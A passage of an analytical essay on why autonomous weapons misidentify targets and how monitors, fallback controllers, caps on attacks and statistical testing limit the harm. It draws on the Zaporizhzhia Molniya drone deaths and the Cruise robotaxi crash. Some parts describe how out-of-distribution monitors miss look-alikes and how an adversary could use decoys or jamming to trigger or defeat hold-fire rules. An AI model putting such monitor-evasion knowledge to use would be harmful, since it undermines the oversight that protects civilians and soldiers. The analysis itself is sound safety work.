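| ImageNet-OOD | 81.2% | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 35.0% | 65.0% |

The last collection is new and consists of look-alikes. Its 655 photographs come from the standard test set for the 1,000 classes, where earlier annotators had labelled them even though no label on the list was correct. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that someone had labelled "electric ray". At least two annotators had to agree on what a photograph showed before it was included. The photographs are harder than a random sample of unfamiliar objects because people had already mislabelled them, but a civilian lorry that resembles a launcher is hard in the same way.

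These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results. A weapon's developers would have to choose one in advance.

Older and smaller tests also show that detectors miss more unfamiliar objects when those objects resemble the familiar ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists results for networks trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. One well-known detector, ViM, accepted 18 percent of handwritten digits as familiar but 49 percent of photographs from a collection of other objects. *ICONIC-444* (2026) includes a task in which the familiar objects are almonds. The detector with the fewest misses on average still accepted 79 percent of pictures of blanched peanuts and 93 percent of those of rye flakes. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a detector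 that flagged pictures at random would accept 95 percent, so this one was barely better than chance on rye flakes.

All of these tests used ordinary photographs. There is less published evidence for radar. *OSAD* (2024), a study of aircraft in radar pictures, notes that earlier researchers had worked on recognising objects of unknown classes in pictures already cropped to one target, but had not studied how to detect them in uncropped pictures.

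### Why look-alikes get through

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better score cannot fix the usual detectors. A recogniser learns only the features that separate the classes in its training data. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as less familiar than a known object only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

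Scores based on the recogniser's uncertainty are an unreliable test of whether an object is unfamiliar, because they measure only the uncertainty in the recogniser's choice among its classes. A familiar object such as a half-hidden tank can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar object can get a confident answer, as the combine harvester did.

Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contained by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, which a real detector's developers could not do. Even then, the classifier could not clearly separate the hardest collections of unfamiliar photographs from the familiar ones. In a related test, keeping only the features that best separated a given collection improved the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one collection did worse on others, so developers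 would need to know in advance what unfamiliar objects the system will meet.

Rozumnyi and colleagues found something similar with models trained on pictures and text together. These models match a picture to written names, so a developer can add names of objects outside the known classes. If the picture fits one of the added names better, the monitor flags it. A language model suggested 20 close relatives of each known class, about 19,600 names in all. Across eight models, the average share of look-alikes accepted fell from 78 to 59 percent, and the best model accepted 51 percent.

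They then gave the models the correct names of the 522 kinds of unfamiliar object in the collection. The average share that the models accepted fell to 14 percent, and the best model accepted only 6 percent. This method isn't usable as a detector because it needs the correct names beforehand, but it shows that the models could detect most of the differences and lacked a list of which ones mattered. The result is more hopeful than Li and colleagues' for objects that developers can list, such as known models of civilian lorry, but it doesn't help with vehicles nobody thought of.

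### Conformal prediction

Instead of giving one class, a recogniser can give a set of classes that is likely to contain the right one. Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets with a guaranteed error rate. Developers take n labelled examples that they did not use in training. For each, they calculate 1 minus the recogniser's confidence in the correct class, so a high number means a bad mistake. They sort these numbers and choose a cut-off q:

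q = the k-th smallest number, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

α is the error rate they are willing to accept. During use, the set contains every class whose confidence is at least 1 − q. If new inputs come from the same source as the n examples, the set contains the correct class with probability at least 1 − α.

With 99 examples and α at 5 percent, q is the 95th smallest number. If q is 0.80, the set includes every class with at least 20 percent confidence. A picture that gets 70 percent for "launcher", 25 percent for "lorry" and 5 percent for "bus" would have the set {launcher, lorry}. The monitor can treat any set with more than one class as a sign of doubt.

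The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it can hold even when performance is poor on the class that matters most. If 90 percent of vehicles are lorries and the rest are launchers, sets that are right 99 percent of the time for lorries and only 59 percent of the time for launchers are still right 95 percent of the time overall.

The guarantee also fails when conditions change, so a cut-off chosen from desert pictures may not work in snow. If an object belongs to none of the listed classes, the set cannot contain its true class, and it may still give no sign of doubt. The harvester, classified as a "launcher" with 84 percent confidence, would produce the set {launcher}, with no alternative listed.

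Developers can use the same ranking method to set the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector. That guarantees the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs, but not the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector catches.

### What no detector can learn

Adding more familiar data to the training set will not remove all of these misses. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect the unfamiliar. They call detection learnable if, in every situation under consideration, the algorithm's average error approaches the lowest that its type of detector could achieve as the training data grows.

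With no limits on the possible situations, they proved that detection is not learnable. The obstacle is overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar object can produce the same input. Take the extreme case in which launchers are familiar, a certain civilian lorry is not, and the two look identical to the sensor. Write α for the share of objects that are lorries and a for the share of objects the detector accepts as familiar. Then:

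detector's error rate = (1 − α)(1 − a) + αa

lowest possible error rate = the smaller of α and 1 − α

The best detector accepts everything if lorries are rare and flags everything if they are common. A detector that accepts everything has an error rate of 10 percent when a tenth of the objects are lorries, but 90 percent when nine-tenths are. The training data contains no lorries, so it can't be used to estimate α, the fraction of objects that are lorries.

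Fang and colleagues then assumed that no input could come from both kinds of object. Detection was still not learnable for many types of detector, because unfamiliar inputs could lie in the gaps between the training examples. They also proved that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, and concluded that these include pictures when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in content and style. But they warned against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

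*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs if there is a gap between them and familiar ones. Suppose a detector measures only a vehicle's length, and its designers know that every unfamiliar vehicle differs in length from every familiar one by more than half a metre. If the training data includes a launcher 7 metres long, any vehicle between 6.5 and 7.5 metres must be familiar. The detector can therefore accept every vehicle within half a metre of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar vehicle, and it will raise fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the familiar lengths.

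Without a gap of known size between the two kinds of object, or some other restriction, detection can be unlearnable even if the two kinds never overlap. By showing this, Garov and Chaudhuri disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The theorems concern the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well in practice because real data is easier than that. The benchmarks are consistent with this, since detectors caught nearly all the plants and about a third of the look-alikes. In war, though, an opponent who builds a decoy is trying to close the gap.

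Reducing an input to a single score creates another blind spot. Many different pictures have the same Mahalanobis distance, for instance. If every familiar picture were replaced with a different one that had the same score, a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag only 5 percent of the replacements. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that such replacements exist for any single score that gives many inputs the same value. The proof doesn't show how often such replacements occur, and combining several scores should make them rarer.

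A monitor that adjusts its own threshold in the field might start treating snow as normal and stop flagging it. But if nobody labels the new pictures, it cannot always distinguish a harmless change in familiar objects from the arrival of unfamiliar ones. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that when the two situations produce the same data, no method without labels or further assumptions can both adapt and keep its full power to detect unfamiliar inputs. The monitor could therefore stop flagging decoys as well as snow.

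### The cost of false alarms

As with rare hostile tracks, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. So 495 of its 590 alarms, or 84 percent, are false.

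The monitor is still useful, because it has removed most of the unfamiliar inputs from those it lets through. It does much less for look-alikes if it catches only 35 percent of them, as in the hardest photograph test:

| | 95% caught | 35% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 35 |
| Familiar inputs flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 84% | 93% |
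| Share of unflagged inputs that are unfamiliar | 0.05% | 0.7% |

When no alarm sounds, the chance that the input is unfamiliar falls from 1 percent to 0.05 percent in the first column, but only to 0.7 percent in the second. In the second case, an operator would be wrong to take silence as reassurance.

Developers can reduce false alarms by setting the monitor to accept 99 percent of familiar inputs. That would leave 99 false alarms in this example, but the monitor would also miss more unfamiliar inputs. *ICONIC-444* recommends testing at this stricter setting for safety-critical uses, and found that existing detectors perform poorly at it. Hodge and colleagues want designers to set numbers for both rates before development starts, instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

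An alarm can be right that an input is unfamiliar and still be unnecessary, since a recogniser may correctly identify a tank in snow despite never having seen snow. The recogniser may also misidentify a tank in familiar desert, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss that error. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that testers should judge a monitor by how many of the recogniser's mistakes it catches. This is a better measure for a weapon, where the harm comes from the mistake. It is also harder to do well on, because methods based on softmax confidence seem worse at finding mistakes than at finding unfamiliar inputs.

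### A simple controller in reserve

An alarm prevents harm only if it changes what the machine does. In the "neural simplex" design by Phan and colleagues, a learned controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks for unsafe behaviour. If the monitor detects any, it gives control to a much simpler program, which engineers can verify mathematically because it is short and follows fixed rules. The monitor has to switch while the simple program can still keep the machine safe.

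Ferreira and colleagues give an example of a rule simple enough to verify. A factory robot must not hit anyone, so it compares its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, as measured by a laser. If v is its speed, t its reaction time and b the rate at which it can brake, it must stop when:

distance to obstacle ≤ vt + v²/(2b)

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, needs 1.2 metres to stop. It doesn't have to recognise what is in its way to apply this limit, because it should stop for a person, a box or a wall.

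A driverless car can't stop for every object a laser detects, so its backup also needs to know what the objects are. If the backup uses the same recogniser as the main system, the same false perception can mislead both. Ferreira and colleagues say that simple controllers without machine learning are hard to design for such systems. Designers usually hand control to a person instead, which can be dangerous when a fast reaction is needed, or use emergency braking, which can be dangerous on a motorway. Braking suits an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway, and Cofer and colleagues combined four different monitors for that case.

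For a weapon, the danger depends on what the target is, and no rule as simple as the robot's can distinguish a launcher from a lorry. A program that holds fire is easy to write and verify, but whether it should hold fire after an alarm depends on what the weapon is defending. The program also starts only when the monitor raises an alarm, so a monitor that accepts 65 percent of look-alikes would fail to trigger it in those cases.

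## When nobody can see or stop the fault

A human supervisor may catch a false perception that a monitor misses, but a weapon with the human out of the loop has no such backup. The supervisor may know things that the weapon's sensors cannot measure, such as a change in a friendly patrol's route. Supervisors who doubt the machine can stop it, and if they react too late, they can still report that something looked wrong. Israeli Patriot crews could not repair the timing error of 1991, but their recordings led the U.S. Army to correct the software.

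In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Scharre (2016) describes the human supervisor as a fail-safe. He accepts that the supervisor may notice a failure only after the weapon has attacked the wrong target, but the supervisor can still prevent further attacks.

### No reliable label after a strike

To improve a recogniser, developers need to know which of its answers were wrong. A one-way drone destroys its camera, its computer and its record of the attack when it explodes. Someone can examine the site later, but a burnt-out wreck may not show whether it was a launcher or a lorry, and a site behind enemy lines may be out of reach. If analysts then assume that the drone hit its intended target, they are treating the recogniser's answer as evidence that the answer was right.

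Missing evidence makes a weapon look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 strikes hit the wrong object, and the army gets evidence of the mistake in a quarter of those cases (these figures are invented). The army knows of 5 mistakes and records an accuracy of 95 percent, when the true figure is 80 percent. If developers add the 95 strikes recorded as correct to the training data, 15 of them will have wrong labels. Nobody learns about the real launchers that the drones flew past, either.

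A weapon's makers may also want to destroy the evidence. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected—so Ukraine shot it down* (2026) describes an autonomous version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of plywood, that Ukrainian crews shot down over Zaporizhzhia. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare, said a separate circuit detonates the drone if somebody opens its top cover.

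### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report (Kramer, 2026), gives the Ukrainian account. Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and when it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall before it reached the target. It had failed to steer round a building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

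Investigators reported physical evidence from this drone and others like it, and drew conclusions from that evidence:

| Reported finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering by radio | Whether the drone chose its target or followed a stored route |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone could analyse pictures in flight | Which objects it recognised on 6 July |
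| Unencrypted pictures of the terrain | It could navigate by landmarks | Whether it knew its position at the end |
| Readable code for recognising targets such as propane tanks | Its developers meant it to find and attack them | Whether it had found any before it hit the wall |

The recognition code is the most important evidence, because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a missing antenna would not by itself prove that the drone selected its own target. It could have been following a programmed route. But nobody has published an independent check of the code. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. The descriptions of the stored pictures and code come from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia.

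Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report, notes that the report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. It is also unclear how a drone that exploded left a readable computer. Kramer attributes the computer to the Zaporizhzhia attack, which involved several drones, so it may have come from one that failed to detonate. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports her view as conditional on the findings being right.

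None of this proves that the recogniser misidentified anything. Russia was deliberately attacking petrol stations that summer. Skai's *Νέος στόχος της Ρωσίας* reports a Ukrainian count of more than 200 stations attacked in June and July, and the deputy mayor of Zaporizhzhia counted 54 such attacks in her city in 24 days. If the drone was heading for propane tanks, its software may have done what its operators wanted, in which case the deaths came from their decision to attack a civilian site.

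The collision with the wall is the clearest sign of a machine error, but its cause is unknown. The software may not have detected the building, or it may have miscalculated the drone's position. It may also have detected the building correctly but turned the drone too slowly, which would not be a false perception. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the developers had trained the system in virtual reality. Training on synthetic images can leave image-recognition software unprepared for real ones, but there is no evidence that this happened here. A pilot watching the video would at least have seen what the camera showed in the last seconds.

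### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The published evidence on a driverless taxi in San Francisco is much better. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator includes a partly redacted technical review by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the report's several timelines:

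| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
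| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The woman survived with severe injuries. If the car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would not have hit her. The car dragged her because its software made a separate mistake about what had happened in the collision.

After a collision, Cruise's software chose how to stop based on what the car had hit and on which side. It treated anything that was not a motor vehicle as a possible person, even an object it could not classify. It could therefore respond cautiously without recognising the woman, but it needed her position. The car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

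The robotaxi then tried to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop out of traffic. Pulling over is often safer than stopping in the road, but here a person was under the car, and it was already in the lane next to the kerb. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, a location error kept the software from detecting this.

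Exponent found no failed hardware or software. Technicians had completed calibration tests that morning, after the car signaled that its right front camera needed recalibration. A wide-angle camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

The car stopped because her body resisted its movement and made a wheel slip. The software still didn't recognise her, but it detected that the car was not moving properly. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The wheel measurements helped because they did not depend on the software's mistaken interpretation of the collision. A weapon's designer could look for similar evidence, but most weapons get no physical feedback from a wrong target until they explode.

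Remote staff in Arizona could see and hear what the car recorded, but they connected only after it had begun pulling over. The car had waited just a twentieth of a second before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a 2024 paper, argues that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging.

Even with nine cameras and people at the scene within 15 minutes, Cruise took hours to understand what its car had done. Shortly after midnight, its press staff drafted a statement saying the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. An engineer sent the first company-wide message about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. An army investigating a drone strike in enemy territory would usually have far less evidence.

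### One error in 200 weapons

Cruise could take its whole fleet off the road after one crash. An army that launches many identical weapons at once cannot withdraw them after the first failure, so it matters a great deal whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose an army launches 200 drones together and each has a 2 percent chance of attacking the wrong object. If their errors are independent, the average is 200 × 0.02 = 4 wrong attacks, and on 96 percent of occasions there will be between one and eight. Now suppose that all the errors have one cause, such as a kind of ground that every drone's software misreads. On 98 percent of occasions no drone makes a mistake, and on the other 2 percent all 200 do:

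| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 28 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | 1.8% | 98% |
| Chance of 200 wrong attacks | Practically zero | 2% |

Most real cases lie somewhere between the two columns. Drones with the same software still see different scenes, so only some of them may meet the condition that causes the error. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two drones, n the number of drones and p the error rate, then:

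variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Setting ρ to 0 gives the first column, and setting it to 1 gives the second. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 2 to 9, because each drone's error is slightly correlated with those of the other 199.

Scharre argues that identical machines carry identical software flaws. He cites a retired general's account of eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Having eight aircraft gave no protection because all eight met the same untested condition on the same flight.

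A shared error is also hard to discover from experience. If 200 drones erred independently, their first attack would almost certainly include a mistake. But an army whose drones share the error could make 20 such attacks and still have a 67 percent chance of seeing no mistakes (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Commanders who had seen none would have good reason to think the drones were excellent.

Commanders can reduce the risk by sending a small group first. If they launch 10 of 200 drones and wait for evidence before launching the rest, a shared error causes 10 wrong attacks instead of 200. This works only if somebody can find out what the 10 hit. If each wrong strike independently has a one-in-four chance of being discovered, there is a 94 percent chance of discovering at least one of the 10. But waiting also warns the enemy, and the other 190 may fly into different conditions.

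### Limits that designers can set

If nobody can correct a weapon after launch, its designers and operators have to limit in advance how much harm a mistake could do. Scharre calls this harm the weapon's "damage potential". It grows with the power of the weapon, the speed and number of its attacks, the area it can reach and the time until somebody can intervene.

Suppose N weapons share a fault. Each can make m attacks, attacks r times a minute, and continues for t minutes before somebody stops it. Then:

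wrong attacks = N × (the smaller of m and r × t)

In a hypothetical fleet of 20 reusable drones, each drone carries 12 missiles and fires one every two minutes. If supervisors notice a fault and stop the drones after four minutes, the fleet makes 40 wrong attacks. Without supervision, it makes 240 before running out of missiles. A cap of three attacks per drone per flight would reduce that to 60, but it would also leave three-quarters of the missiles unused when the software was right.

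A single-use drone can attack only once, so the total number of attacks depends on how many drones an army launches. A cap on attacks by the whole group would require the drones to exchange data on what they had attacked, and jamming could prevent that. Operators can avoid this problem by dividing the permitted attacks among the drones before launch.

Limits on area and time let people use outside knowledge before launch. An operator who knows that a valley contains no civilians can confine the weapon to it, but that knowledge goes out of date. If civilian vehicles enter at random at an average of one an hour, the chance that at least one has entered after t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which is 15 percent after ten minutes and 95 percent after three hours. Scharre thinks that, with enough restriction in time and space, armed forces could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some places without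 civilians, such as under the sea.

A geographical limit protects people outside it only if the weapon can determine its own position. Beskrestnov said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that the autonomous Molniyas have no satellite navigation and find their way by camera. A geographical limit on such a drone would depend on the same camera as its target recogniser, so fog or snow could make both fail. A timer is more independent of the camera. Even the faulty time conversion at Dhahran was wrong by only a third of a second after 100 hours, which would hardly matter for a weapon that had to stop after ten minutes.

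When the time is up, the weapon has to become harmless. It could switch off its fuse, although an unexploded warhead on the ground remains dangerous. It could also destroy itself over an empty area, if it can recognise and reach one. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, since Russian developers added an extra detonation circuit to a very cheap drone to protect their secrets. A person cannot send an abort command by radio to a drone that has no antenna.

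Returning control to a person also requires a communication link and enough time for the person to act. Cruise's remote staff had a working connection but no chance to use it, because the car didn't wait for them. A drone that loses its link could circle until the link returns, but it would use up fuel and be easier to shoot down. Its designer must also decide in advance whether it attacks or disarms itself when fuel runs low.

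### When holding fire is dangerous

Disarming usually makes a drone that hunts lorries behind the front miss one target, but if a missile defence disarms, the people it protects can die, as 28 soldiers did at Dhahran when their battery did not engage a Scud. If a defence system holds fire whenever its monitor raises an alarm, and the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of real missiles, the system will let through an average of two missiles in a raid of 40.

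A shared fault could do more harm. If the attacker used a new type of missile, the monitor might flag all 40 as unfamiliar and switch the defence off when it was most needed. An attacker who learned that the system holds fire when something looks unfamiliar could cause this deliberately, with jamming or strange decoys.

Firing automatically is also dangerous, since the same fault could lead a battery to shoot down several friendly aircraft. One way to reduce both risks is to keep friendly aircraft out of a section of sky during an expected raid and allow automatic fire only there, for a few minutes and a limited number of shots. The weapon then depends less on telling friends from enemies. The closed area would have to include everywhere the interceptor might go, since in Hawley's account of 2003 a missile fired at a false track hit a real F/A-18. This approach also requires somebody to expect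 the raid and pilots to know about the closure. The Tornado's crew were following the prescribed route home when a Patriot battery shot them down.

### Scharre's argument and the case for autonomy

Scharre compares an autonomous weapon that works properly and lawfully in most conditions with a similar weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack. Even if both are equally likely to fail, he argues, the autonomous one can do far more damage before anyone stops it, and many identical weapons may fail together. Better design and testing reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because complex systems have too many possible states to check. By his figures, rigorous testing has in some cases cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, 20 million lines, roughly the size of the F-35 fighter's software, would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though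 many might be harmless. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's code to zero, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thinks the same labour-intensive process would be unfeasible for millions.

Scharre's argument depends on the person working as a fail-safe. A person who approves every proposal would let the shared error through 200 times. People can share errors too. The Patriot crews of 2003 had similar training and trust in the software, and the staff who planned the Minab strike relied on one outdated record. Scharre partly anticipates this objection by assuming that the operator has enough information to make a real decision. When that is true, separate approvals help because the operator can stop after the first bad result.

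Jamming can remove the option that Scharre prefers. Once the radio link fails, the remaining choices are to use an autonomous weapon, use one that flies to fixed coordinates, or not attack. Autonomy also protects drone pilots, who have become prime targets in Ukraine. Kramer reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI, because a bomb or shell has no way to detect what it will hit.

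This is a fair point if the alternative is an unguided shell, but it is weaker if the alternative is a piloted drone. A drone's ability to see also helps civilians only if its recogniser is accurate and its operators want to spare them, and in Zaporizhzhia the programmed destination was a petrol station. Jamming does not always force armies to remove the person, either. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia is testing a Molniya drone connected to its operator by a glass fibre, which jammers cannot affect. The operator can still watch the video and call off the strike, but the army still has a pilot to protect and the drone is tied to a cable.

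Saturation attacks are the harder case for Scharre, because a perfect link doesn't give people more time. If 30 missiles arrive within a minute and two operators each need 10 seconds to approve a shot, they can approve only 12. The other 18 get through unless the system may fire without their approval. The operators could instead approve automatic fire once for the whole raid, within fixed limits on area, time and number of shots. They would still control when the machine may fire but could no longer reject individual wrong tracks. The limit on shots would then cap how many mistakes the battery could make before a person had to decide again.

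## What testing can show before and after fielding

Limits on area, time and shots cap the harm a faulty weapon can do, but commanders also need to know how often it will attack the wrong thing. Most of what they know before a war comes from tests. A weapon that has never failed a test may still fail in use, and a short calculation shows how often.

### How many clean trials are enough

Write p for the chance that the weapon fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

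(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and:

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact formula gives these numbers:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

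If the weapon fails once during testing, testers need about 4,740 trials in total to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, so even a very good weapon can fall short by chance.

Patriot's record in 2003 shows how much testing it takes to establish that mistaken shootdowns are rare. There were two in the 41,000 sorties the coalition flew in the war's first 30 days, or about one in 20,500. To show before the war that the rate was no higher than that, testers would have needed about 61,000 sorties without a mistaken shootdown, roughly 50% more than the coalition flew in those 30 days.

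The true failure rate may be lower than the bound, and after 3,000 clean trials it could be zero. Engineers who have inspected a short hand-written rule may have good reasons to think its failure rate is far below 1 in 1,000. A learned recogniser is much harder to inspect, so they depend more on the trials.

### Conditions the trials leave out

The rule of three applies only if conditions in the field occur in the same mix as in the trials. If 30 of 3,000 clean trials took place in snow, the bound is 0.1 percent for the whole mix but about 10 percent for snow. A winter war would shift the distribution, so the 0.1 percent would no longer apply.

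Test coverage is the share of relevant conditions that the tests include. Each new factor multiplies the number of conditions. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three levels of light, four viewing angles and ten enemy countermeasures make 2,400 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination would take about 7 million trials in total, all without a failure.

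Testers can run far fewer tests if they assume that the factors act separately, for example that fog reduces performance about as much in a wood as in a town. This assumption is often reasonable for a motor or a radio but riskier for a learned recogniser. Shaya's radar network coped with a steep viewing angle for 30 vehicles but did very badly at the same angle with another 10, although it had been trained on all 40 at a shallow angle.

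The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the recogniser gets either all the frames of a flight right or all of them wrong, 30 test flights with 100 video frames each count as 30 trials, not 3,000, and the bound is 10 percent again.

### Simulation and the search for failures

Simulated trials are cheap, and they can include events that nobody would stage, such as a friendly jet diving towards a live missile battery. But they measure how often the weapon fails in the simulator. Every real failure is either one that the simulator would also have produced or one that it would have missed, so:

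real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + chance that simulator and reality disagree

If a million simulated runs produce no failures, the failure rate in simulation is below about 3 in a million. To bound how often the simulator disagrees with reality, testers have to run real trials and simulate the same ones. If the results match in all of 300 such trials, testers have shown only that the two disagree less than about 1 percent of the time. Adding the two bounds limits the real failure rate to about 1 percent, which is no better than testers would get from 300 real trials without a failure and no simulator.

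Engineers can learn more from simulated tests if they have other grounds for trusting the simulator. Physics gives them those grounds when they simulate a missile's path, but nobody has an equally good theory of how mud and leaves change a lorry's appearance.

Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving they are rare. A program can alter a scene step by step, keeping each change that lowers the recogniser's score for the right answer, until the recogniser gets it wrong. A red team of people playing the enemy can do the same in the field with paint and decoys. Within days, either method may find a fault that would appear only once in 10,000 random trials.

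A deliberate search for faults can't measure the failure rate, however. If a weapon fails in 10 of 50 scenes that testers chose because they were difficult, its failure rate in use isn't 20 percent. Testers can correct for their choice if they know how often each kind of scene occurs, but an opponent who discovers a fault can make a rare scene common. And when a search finds nothing, the weapon may still have a fault that the testers didn't think of.

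### Testing a retrained recogniser

Retraining a recogniser to cope with snow can also change how it classifies objects in the desert, so the earlier trials, strictly speaking, tested different software. Suppose a recogniser passes 3,000 trials, developers retrain it, and the new version passes all 300 of its own trials. Based on those 300 alone, the 95 percent upper bound on the new version's failure rate is about 1 percent. The first 3,000 trials can lower that bound only to the extent that developers can show that the new version behaves like the old one.

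Developers can partly retest a new version by running it on recordings from the earlier trials, which costs little. But when a recogniser steers a drone, its output affects where the camera points next, and a recording can't show what the camera would have seen with the new version steering. If developers repeatedly adjust the software after seeing its results on the same recordings, they also end up fitting it to them, so the test gradually becomes part of the training.

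This matters for software like Maven's, which contractors retrained overnight for Ukraine. A quick update may be right when a recogniser has plainly failed, but nobody can run 3,000 new field trials of the updated version overnight.

### The American directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a person has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

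The directive requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep its engagements within the time and area its commanders intend. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to target. After software changes, testers must check that the safety features still work. Most weapons that select their own targets also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, though some supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt.

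The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify how much judgement is enough, and the appropriate level can vary from one weapon to the next. This flexibility allows the rule to cover both a missile defence system and a drone that hunts lorries, but makes it hard to prove that anyone has broken it.

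The 2023 directive may soon change. President Trump ordered an updated version in June 2026 to account for AI's new capabilities, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). No replacement had become public by early December, so the 2023 version appears to still be in force.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision from April 2026. The revision describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.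 The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice and the revision was describing the future.

#### Cuts to the test office

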